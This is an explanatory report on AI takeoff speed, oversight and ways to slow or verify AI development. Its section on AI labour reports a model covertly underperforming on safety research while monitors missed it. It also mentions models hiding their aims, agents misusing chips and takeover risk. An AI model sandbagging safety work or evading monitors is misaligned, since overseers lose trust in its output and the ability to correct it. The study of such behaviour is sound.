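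The trigger also has to come early enough. Li and colleagues offer a way to calculate how early when each improvement doubles software efficiency. For a 95% chance of finishing in time, a response can take at most about 2.15 times the current expected doubling time. A one-year response would have to start while doublings still took at least 5.6 months on average. In the worked example, doublings take 4.5 months from the beginning, so a one-year response would miss the 95% threshold even if it started on the first day. The longest response that meets the threshold would take 9.7 months, or 29 days if automation first sped up progress tenfold.

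The calculation assumes that people know the model's parameters, which they don't. But it suggests tying emergency plans to the current pace of progress instead of a calendar date, because each time the pace doubles, the time available for a safe response halves.

### Can AI labour make up for lost calendar time?

Even in a short takeoff, a company could do a lot of safety research by assigning thousands of fast AI researchers to it. In the PHP case, AI helped researchers find the flaws before attackers used them. It is unclear whether AI can do the safety work that matters most, and whether people could rely on the results.

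The evidence is encouraging for problems with a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic do alignment research, which is work on making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

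AI agents are well suited to working on failures that can be measured, because they can try a method, see the score and try again. It is much harder to find out whether a very capable model is hiding its aims, since a model that has learned to hide them may get the same score as one with nothing to hide. Results from small models may not carry over to the largest ones, and checking this requires more training runs, which take calendar time however fast the researchers think.

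AI is much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would average 50%, and would reach 60% on 92 pairs about one time in thirty. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

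The test is small, and even people often disagree with the labels. But if AI does have such poor judgement here, a company couldn't add thousands of AIs as safety researchers and let them work unsupervised. People would have to choose the projects, and they would still work at human speed. This is less of a problem for capabilities research, because a company can often test an idea by training a model and checking its score.

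AI may also put less effort into safety research. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) compares matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities research. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI linked it to the model's ethical doubts but didn't find the exact cause.

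If the same gap held across a company's research, safety teams would need 1.6 times as much AI labour as capabilities teams to complete the same number of tasks. They could compensate if they knew about the gap, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI thinks openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring. An open refusal would also have wasted less time, since researchers could have given the work to someone else instead of building on poor results.

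Suppose these problems can be solved, and a company gives a fixed share of its AI labour to oversight, meaning research on aligning, monitoring and controlling AI. Li and colleagues ask whether oversight would keep up with AI's abilities. They use a second growth equation:

dS/dt = c_S · S^(1−β_S) · (θ · k · A)^λ_S

Here S is the quality of oversight and θ (theta) is the share of AI labour that works on it. As before, A is software efficiency and k converts it into research labour. λ_S measures how much oversight research speeds up with extra labour, and β_S measures how quickly improvements in oversight get harder to find.

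Both kinds of research benefit from better AI, so the result depends on the difference between λ and β in each. As software efficiency approaches infinity, oversight falls further behind if λ_S − β_S is smaller than λ − β, and pulls ahead if it is larger. Giving oversight a larger fixed share helps at any given moment but doesn't change which side pulls ahead. If the two differences are equal, the share determines the final ratio.

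For example, suppose λ is 1.40 for both kinds of research, so extra labour helps them equally, but β is 1.01 for capabilities and 2.02 for oversight. Late in the run, oversight improves only with the square root of software efficiency, so when software becomes 100 times as efficient, oversight becomes 10 times as good. Raising oversight's share of AI labour from 10% to 20% makes oversight about 1.75 times as good at any given level of software. But once software has improved another threefold, the ratio of oversight to ability is back where it would have been. Near the end of the 17-month example, that threefold improvement takes roughly a month.

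Oversight could still fall behind if AI progress were slower. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a company moves more and more AI labour out of capabilities research, until software improves at a steady percentage rate. Oversight falls behind anyway, because the difficulty of finding further improvements to it rises too quickly.

Nobody has measured λ_S or β_S, so we don't know whether S or A would grow faster. Li and colleagues also warn that the ratio of S to A may not be a good measure of safety. Oversight might only need to catch a few dangerous behaviours, and a larger share could achieve that early even if the ratio fell later. Since real progress never reaches infinity, the first few months could matter more than the mathematical limit.

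Covert underperformance could also affect the race. If AI always did 40% less on safety tasks, this would have the same effect as a smaller share and wouldn't change which side pulls ahead. If the gap widened as models became more capable, it would lower λ_S, and oversight could lose a race it would otherwise have won. The gap did widen from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but two models are too few to show a trend.

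Excellent AI research is useful only if the people in charge can act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Governments can change their security and purchasing rules, train staff and test AI advisers before a takeoff begins. If they start only when progress is accelerating, officials may spend the first months of the takeoff waiting for permission to use AI that could help them.

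## Could deliberate measures slow or smooth a takeoff?

People could also gain time to respond by slowing the takeoff itself. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "capability restraint". He says safe development also needs progress in safety research and the ability to judge how risky the next step is.

In the growth equation, software improves faster when more AI labour and more chips go into research, and more slowly when improvements take longer to reach the AI researchers. Measures to slow a takeoff could target any of these three factors or limit the pace of improvement directly. Releasing models in smaller steps could make a takeoff less abrupt for everyone outside the laboratory, though it would not slow the improvement itself.

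### Giving AI other work

Once AI does all of a company's research, the company could assign some of the AI labour to safety, oversight or products instead of better software. Any company could do this on its own, and a government could set a minimum share.

Li and colleagues calculate that if a company diverts a constant share θ of its AI labour, the time to infinity is multiplied by (1 − θ)^(−λ). With the λ of 1.40 in their worked example, diverting half the labour multiplies the time by about 2.6, from 16.65 months to 44. Diverting a tenth adds less than three months.

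Diverting half the AI labour slows the run far less if λ is about 0.31, the value implied by an eightfold first jump. The run then takes about nine and a half months without the diversion and just under twelve with it. To cancel the jump altogether, the company would have to divert about 99.9% of its AI labour, leaving roughly as much research labour as its human staff used to supply.

Diverting a constant share of labour from capabilities research only postpones the explosion, because the labour that remains still grows as software improves. To keep software improving at a steady percentage rate, the company has to divert a growing share. Li and colleagues show that, at any given level of software efficiency, the share needed depends only on r, the returns to software research. In the worked example, it is 47% when software is ten times as efficient as at the start, and 85% when it is a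 thousand times as efficient. The table also gives the shares for two other values of r.

| Software efficiency (start = 1) | Share to divert if r is 1.2 | If r is 1.39 | If r is 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 47% | 66% |
| 100 | 54% | 72% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 85% | 96% |

With the middle column's shares, software efficiency would keep doubling every 4.5 months, so a thousandfold improvement would take 45 months, compared with 15.5 months if the company diverted nothing. By the end, the labour diverted to other work would be about 850 times as large as the company's entire AI workforce at the start.

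Steady growth continues at whatever pace it starts. If automation first made progress ten times as fast, software would double every two weeks with the same shares, and the thousandfold improvement would take four and a half months. The company would therefore need to divert a large share on the first day and a rising share afterwards.

Someone would also have to decide which work counts as diverted to safety research. Teaching models to follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes them better AI researchers. A company under pressure could label much of its ordinary work as safety research.

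### A waiting period for new models

A company or regulator could require every new model to pass a period of testing before it does any AI research. In the growth equation, the testing period adds to the delay D, which keeps software efficiency from reaching infinity. In the long run, the number of software doublings takes about 2.1 times D to double. That doubling time is 6.4 months with three months of training, and adding three months of testing raises it to 12.7 months.

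The early effect matters more to people trying to respond. Suppose automation makes progress ten times as fast and training takes three months. Software then improves about 2,800-fold in the first year. If each generation of AI researchers also has to go through three months of testing, software improves about 115-fold in that year and needs another six and a half months to reach 2,800-fold. The delay is longer than three months because the testing is repeated for every generation.

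A short review does very little by comparison. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview would add about 1% to a three-month delay.

The rule would also have to cover every way of improving the AI workforce. If a company could immediately give the old model better tools or run more copies of it on the same chips, part of the feedback loop would have no delay. The company could also save up improvements during the test and put them all into the next model, so progress would come in bigger jumps.

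Companies would probably ask to shorten the tests as AI got better at running them. This would be reasonable for any single test, but if the waiting period shrank along with everything else, it would no longer be a fixed delay and the loop could speed up again. A minimum in calendar time, such as 60 days, would prevent that. It would also keep people waiting when the tests had finished early, and companies would constantly complain about it.

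### Fewer chips

Chips affect the growth equation twice. Ord calculates AI labour by multiplying the computing power available to run AI researchers by software efficiency, so a company with half the chips has half the AI researchers. It also has half the computing power for their experiments.

Taking away chips could therefore slow research much more than giving the AI other work. Suppose λ is 0.31 for labour alone but 1.40 for labour and experiments together, which is one way to reconcile the two values. Diverting half the labour would then make research about 1.2 times slower, and taking away half of all research chips would make it 2.6 times slower.

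A cap that only stops the stock of chips from growing is weaker, because a software intelligence explosion needs no new chips and could go ahead anyway. The cap would still stop new chips from speeding it up, and it would rule out the kinds of explosion that depend on AI improving chip technology and production.

A limit on the size of single training runs or experiments could hold back research even when a company has plenty of chips, if useful experiments have to be nearly as big as the largest training runs. If small experiments are enough, AI researchers would run more of them instead.

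Better software also weakens any limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. Once software is ten times as efficient, a training run at the limit produces a model that would once have needed ten times as many calculations. To keep the strongest legal model from improving, a regulator would have to halve the limit every 4.5 months at today's pace of software progress, or every two weeks at ten times that pace.

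Governments are better placed than companies to impose these caps, because few firms make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. But a cap would be almost useless against the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, which might cost only about $13,000 to train.

### Speed limits and planned stops

A regulator could limit the output of research rather than its inputs. Ord briefly mentions speed limits on how much AI's abilities may rise per month, compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some kinds of recursive self-improvement. He says laws, industry standards or company policies could impose these measures. Chan and colleagues also recommend a speed limit, and want governments to set safety requirements that companies must meet before they continue.

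Suppose a limit kept software from improving faster than twice its initial pace in the worked example, or one doubling every 2.25 months. The limit would have no effect for the first eight months. After that, software would improve at a steady rate instead of accelerating, and a thousandfold improvement would take 25 months instead of 15.5. If automation began with a tenfold jump in pace, the limit would apply from the first day, and the same improvement would take 22 months instead of seven weeks.

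A speed limit has a big advantage over the other measures because nobody needs to know r or λ to set it, but the speed is hard to measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic was too uncertain to show whether a company had broken a twofold limit. New models also arrive every month or two, so under a strictly monthly limit, measured progress would be zero in some months and far too high in others.

*AI #197*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi, quoted in earlier sections), reports that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, meaning its models before post-training, to help pace the whole field. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute. But OpenAI's models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their perplexity hardly changed, so a limit based on it would have missed most of that progress. Companies would also have a strong reason to focus on whatever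 the limit didn't cover.

The idea of a speed limit on AI progress predates any sign of a takeoff. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson urged AI companies to state publicly how fast they could advance while still catching new dangers. He didn't propose a number, but he thought no company was ready for software progress at ten times the usual pace.

Davidson also proposed two warning signs. Either should make a company pause unless its protections were already in place:

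- Software makes three years of progress, at the 2020–2023 rate, in less than 18 months.
- AI can do a wide range of difficult AI research tasks by itself.

The first sign was meant to catch a gradual acceleration and the second a sudden one. If Anthropic's software is improving about three times as fast as before, as the rough estimate in an earlier section suggests, Anthropic has probably passed the first sign or soon will. The baseline years differ, though, and the estimate depends on how much of past progress came from software.

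A planned stop needs a threshold that comes early enough. Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026 AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If a government began drafting rules at 26%, to take effect at 50%, AI might reach 50% before the rules were ready.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has a plan for a much longer transition that includes a deliberate pause. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", not a single year. In the version that Daniel Kokotajlo explains to Rodriguez and Cox, development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI is better than top human experts but not vastly so. Countries use tradable permits for computing power to limit growth to one doubling a year, and they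 can extend the pause indefinitely if nobody has worked out how to align stronger AI. Even under this plan, world output grows by about 85% in a year in the early 2030s, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs.

### Making a limit hold

Enforcing a limit requires someone who can see when a company is breaking it and can stop the company. Chan and colleagues recommend placing auditors inside the leading companies. They would also require the companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their AI is improving, how they divide their research spending and whether AI takes part in important decisions. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI has announced it will let in at least some outside evaluators.

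Chan and colleagues want monitoring of the riskiest experiments and a way to shut them down. They also suggest doing AI research on isolated computer networks, which might have prevented the incident that led OpenAI to pause in September. Isolation would also slow research a little, since AI agents couldn't search the internet or use outside services.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) sets out less ambitious rules. They come from a two-day workshop with 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government in several countries. In 2024 an international group of scientists had said that no AI should improve itself or other AIs without human approval and help, but hadn't settled what meaningful approval would be. The workshop agreed on four safeguards:

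- Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their AI, even when AI does that work.
- They should be able to detect AI agents misusing the company's chips, for example to start a training run that nobody approved.
- They should tell their governments quickly about any catastrophic risk that comes out of automated research.
- They should protect their software from theft, by people or by AI, once rapid self-improvement to dangerous levels becomes possible.

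The first of these measures could act like a speed limit, though none of them actually is one. If people really have to understand how each new model was trained and tested, each cycle of AI development includes a step that runs at human speed. Ten thousand AIs doing research might produce a new training method in a day, and the staff might need a month to understand it. A company in a hurry would be tempted to accept an AI's summary instead, and the requirement would then no longer slow development.

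Davidson's 2023 list of protections overlaps with this one and includes security good enough to keep out a foreign state. He also wanted outside approval for the most important decisions, partly to ease competitive pressure. He reasoned that Anthropic could worry a little less about OpenAI if it knew that OpenAI needed permission from a responsible government agency before rushing ahead.

### Smaller and earlier releases

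Releasing models more often is meant to reduce the size of the steps everyone else has to cope with. It doesn't slow research, and the extra revenue and attention might even speed it up.

If software improved ten times as fast as today and the public got a new model every 15 weeks, each model would use software about 200 times as efficient as its predecessor's. With a release every month, the factor would be less than five. Monthly releases would let hospitals, banks and software developers meet each new danger in a milder form first, and would give them several chances to correct a mistake.

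Organisations would also have only a month between models. Most couldn't test a model, change their rules and train their staff in that time, so they might skip models and face the large steps anyway. Frequent releases would help most with problems that people can fix in days, such as software flaws.

Early release also gives more people access to dangerous abilities. Giving a model first to the defenders who most need to prepare, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is one way to smooth a takeoff without giving criminals access.

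Davidson suggested a similar approach inside companies. If the warning signs were ambiguous, a company would first give a new model to a very small fraction of its employees and use surveys and randomised trials to measure how much more they got done. It would then know roughly how much the model was likely to accelerate research before the whole company used it.

### Would a pause make the later takeoff sharper?

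In November 2026, Paul Christiano called on AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. He told Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and that the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

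Christiano is asking for a pause now partly because stopping later would be harder. A company that stopped during an intelligence explosion would have an extremely powerful model that someone might steal. In the lectures introduced by 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says that people should probably slow down until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow or stop when it matters.

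The main objection is that a pause creates an overhang. Christiano's pause would stop algorithms from improving, but factories would keep making chips, and scientists would keep having ideas even if they couldn't test them at full scale. When the pause ended, companies would have far more chips and ideas to use, and the takeoff would be shorter than if they had never stopped.

The growth equation gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose AI has just taken over the research, as in the worked example, but the number of chips doubles every year. Without a pause, the new chips shorten the time the equation takes to reach infinity from 16.65 months to 10.5. Now suppose everyone pauses for two years.

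| What happens during the two years | Length of the run afterwards | Time from today to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 10.5 months | 10.5 months |
| Research stops, chips keep doubling every year | 2.2 months | 26 months |
| The same, but ideas build up at half today's pace | 1.1 months | 25 months |
| Research and chip growth both stop | 10.5 months | 34.5 months |

In the second row, four times as many chips make research about seven times as fast. The third row assumes that companies can use the stored ideas immediately, so their software becomes six times as efficient on the first day. Both increases would be less abrupt because training takes time.

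The objection is right that the later takeoff is sharper, and this is serious for people relying on a warning. After software had doubled three times, they would have about three and a half months left without a pause, compared with about four weeks with the pause in the second row. But the pause gives them more time before that point, because the end comes 15 months later, and they know from the start that it is coming.

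A pause is therefore useful for preparations that people can make in advance, such as better security or emergency laws, but counterproductive for anything they can learn only by watching the takeoff happen. The example also uses the high λ. If extra chips helped only by adding researchers, and λ were 0.31, four times as many chips would shorten the later run by about a third instead of four fifths.

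One reply is to cap chips as well. With that cap, shown in the last row of the table, the pause adds its full two years and the takeoff is no sharper than before. Capping chips is a much bigger demand, because it would restrict an industry worth trillions of dollars that also makes chips for other uses. The permits in Kokotajlo's plan would be one way to impose the cap.

Companies could also restart in steps. With four times as many chips, they could begin by using a quarter of them for AI research and add more only as each new model passed its tests. The run would then start no faster than it would have two years before. But a company that broke the agreement could use the remaining chips to speed up sevenfold overnight. A large stock of unused chips makes cheating more tempting, so restarting in steps works better if chip growth has stopped too.

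The last reply is that the comparison leaves out what people do with the time. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. If two years of work could raise those odds a lot, a two-month takeoff after that work might be safer than a ten-month takeoff that began today. If the work would achieve little without much more capable AI to experiment on, people would get the shorter takeoff and little benefit from the delay. Kokotajlo's group and Christiano both expect the time to be useful. I. J. Good's successors have been studying the problem for decades, which could mean either that the work is slow or that they haven't had much to work with until now.

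Other critics fear the opposite of an overhang, that progress would stay slow after a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI is advancing so fast because investors keep putting in more money, and that a pause would frighten them off. AI would then advance only as fast as chips got cheaper. The paper also claims that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), published earlier the same month, argues that people are unlikely to forget about a technology this valuable, so the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low.

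The two criticisms weaken each other. If investors leave, companies buy fewer chips and the overhang is smaller. If investors stay, the overhang grows but restarting is easy. One reason to expect them to stay, from an interview that Reed summarises, is that current models can do far more than customers have yet asked of them. Companies could keep selling better products during a pause, and would keep buying chips to run them. They could switch those chips to research when the pause ended.

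### How much of a lead can a company spend?

A company that slows down alone can do so only until its rivals catch up. With a four-month lead, it could stop completely for four months or continue at half speed for eight. In general, the time it has is its lead divided by the fraction of its speed that it gives up. If λ is 1.40, diverting half its AI labour would cut its speed to 38% of normal and use up a four-month lead in about six and a half months.

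The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are roughly four months behind the best closed models available to the public. They are probably further behind the best unreleased American models, but nobody outside the companies can measure that gap. One American company's lead over another may be much shorter than either gap.

China is much further behind in chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Comparing two sites can't give the ratio for two countries. But if a rival had 7% of the leader's chips and equally good software, the growth equation implies that its automated research would be about 40 times slower with a λ of 1.40. With a λ of 0.31, and ignoring experiments, it would be 2.3 times slower.

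A lead in chips is harder to lose than a lead in models, because a thief can copy a model in hours but can't copy a data centre. If China stole the best American model during a pause, it would still need the chips to run millions of copies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up on their own, even if the top American companies paused for a long time. He agrees with Christiano that theft could be much more dangerous, because a company that had paused for safety would suddenly be level with a rival less able to be careful.

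For either value of λ, the leader could slow to less than half speed after a theft and still keep pace with a rival that had 7% of its chips. This is a more comfortable position than the one Christiano describes, but it depends on the gap in chips lasting and on leaders staying calm enough to trust the calculation.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and says authoritarian states mustn't build AI first. He supports slowing down in other ways, including through legislation, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

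Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that the United States' lead over China is far too short for the slowdown that safety requires, which he thinks would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China, and try to slow China down as well.

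On timing alone, Lifland's plan is better if safety work needs years, and Amodei's approach is better if it needs months. Neither man can prove how long it needs. Lifland's plan also starts awkwardly, because the pause uses up the lead from the day it begins. With a four-month lead, negotiators would have to make visible progress by the spring.

Some people think companies should stop even without an agreement. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz responds to Alexander's criticism of this strategy, which Alexander named "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Alexander supports a global pause but expects the attempt to fail. If it does, he wants careful companies and employees to still be in the race, rather than to have left it to careless ones. Mowshowitz answers that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason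 to continue, and that resignations from leading laboratories clearly raise the alarm.

If Alexander is right about the odds, a company that stops alone loses its influence on the outcome and gives the world only a few extra weeks or months. His argument is weaker for a company well behind the leaders, which has little influence to lose.

### Agreements that rivals can check

An agreement to slow down together removes the limit that a short lead imposes. According to Reed's interview, fewer than ten chief executives and political leaders would have to agree, and together they might be able to slow the most advanced development substantially.

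To slow a takeoff, competing firms would have to trust each other. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a game-theory paper about two firms that can stop or keep racing towards a disaster. Each is unsure whether the other is rational enough to stop. In an equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing its plan alone. If trust is low, both firms race in every equilibrium and the disaster is certain. With a middling amount of trust, both stop at once in one equilibrium and race to disaster in another. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

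In the middle case, which may be the most realistic, the same two firms with the same aims could end up safe or ruined depending on what each expects the other to do. That gives some reason for hope, because a public promise, a shared standard or a first step by one side could be enough to change the result. But the model has only two players and one disaster that both want to avoid. In practice, some companies and governments don't believe the danger is real.

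Firms need less trust in each other if they can detect cheating quickly. In the same paper, a pause becomes self-enforcing once each firm can discover quickly enough that the other has restarted. Under the growth equation, if a cheat's automated research ran at ten times today's pace, its software would become about 1.4 times as efficient in a week, nearly five times in a month and 100 times in three months. Inspectors might therefore have to notice within about two weeks to keep the cheat from doubling its software's efficiency.

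Davidson pointed out in 2023 that software progress is much harder to observe than growth in chips. Anthropic could estimate roughly how much computing power OpenAI would have and when, but it couldn't see how fast OpenAI's algorithms were improving. If AI progress came to depend entirely on software, companies would lose their best guide to each other's progress just when suspicion was most dangerous.

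Inspectors would therefore have to learn about software by monitoring chips. They could count the chips in each data centre and check whether they were being used to run customers' requests, train a model or do research. No inspector can yet do this in a rival country without seeing secrets that the country would refuse to show. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop tools for such inspections before they need an agreement, and to begin sharing incident reports across borders. They also want governments to make clear how military deterrence would apply during an intelligence explosion, so that a country afraid of falling behind doesn't start a war by mistake.

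The first steps would cost little compared with what AI companies spend. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main US government body for testing AI, at least $84 million a year. It also wants intelligence agencies to learn more about foreign AI development, and the United States and China to start discussing how to verify an agreement.

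Those talks could begin without agreement on when a takeoff will come. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. Both agree that the world needs a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if the two countries may soon need a treaty. Tools for checking data centres could take years to develop, while a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage in a few months, so work on the tools needs to start long before inspectors have to use them.
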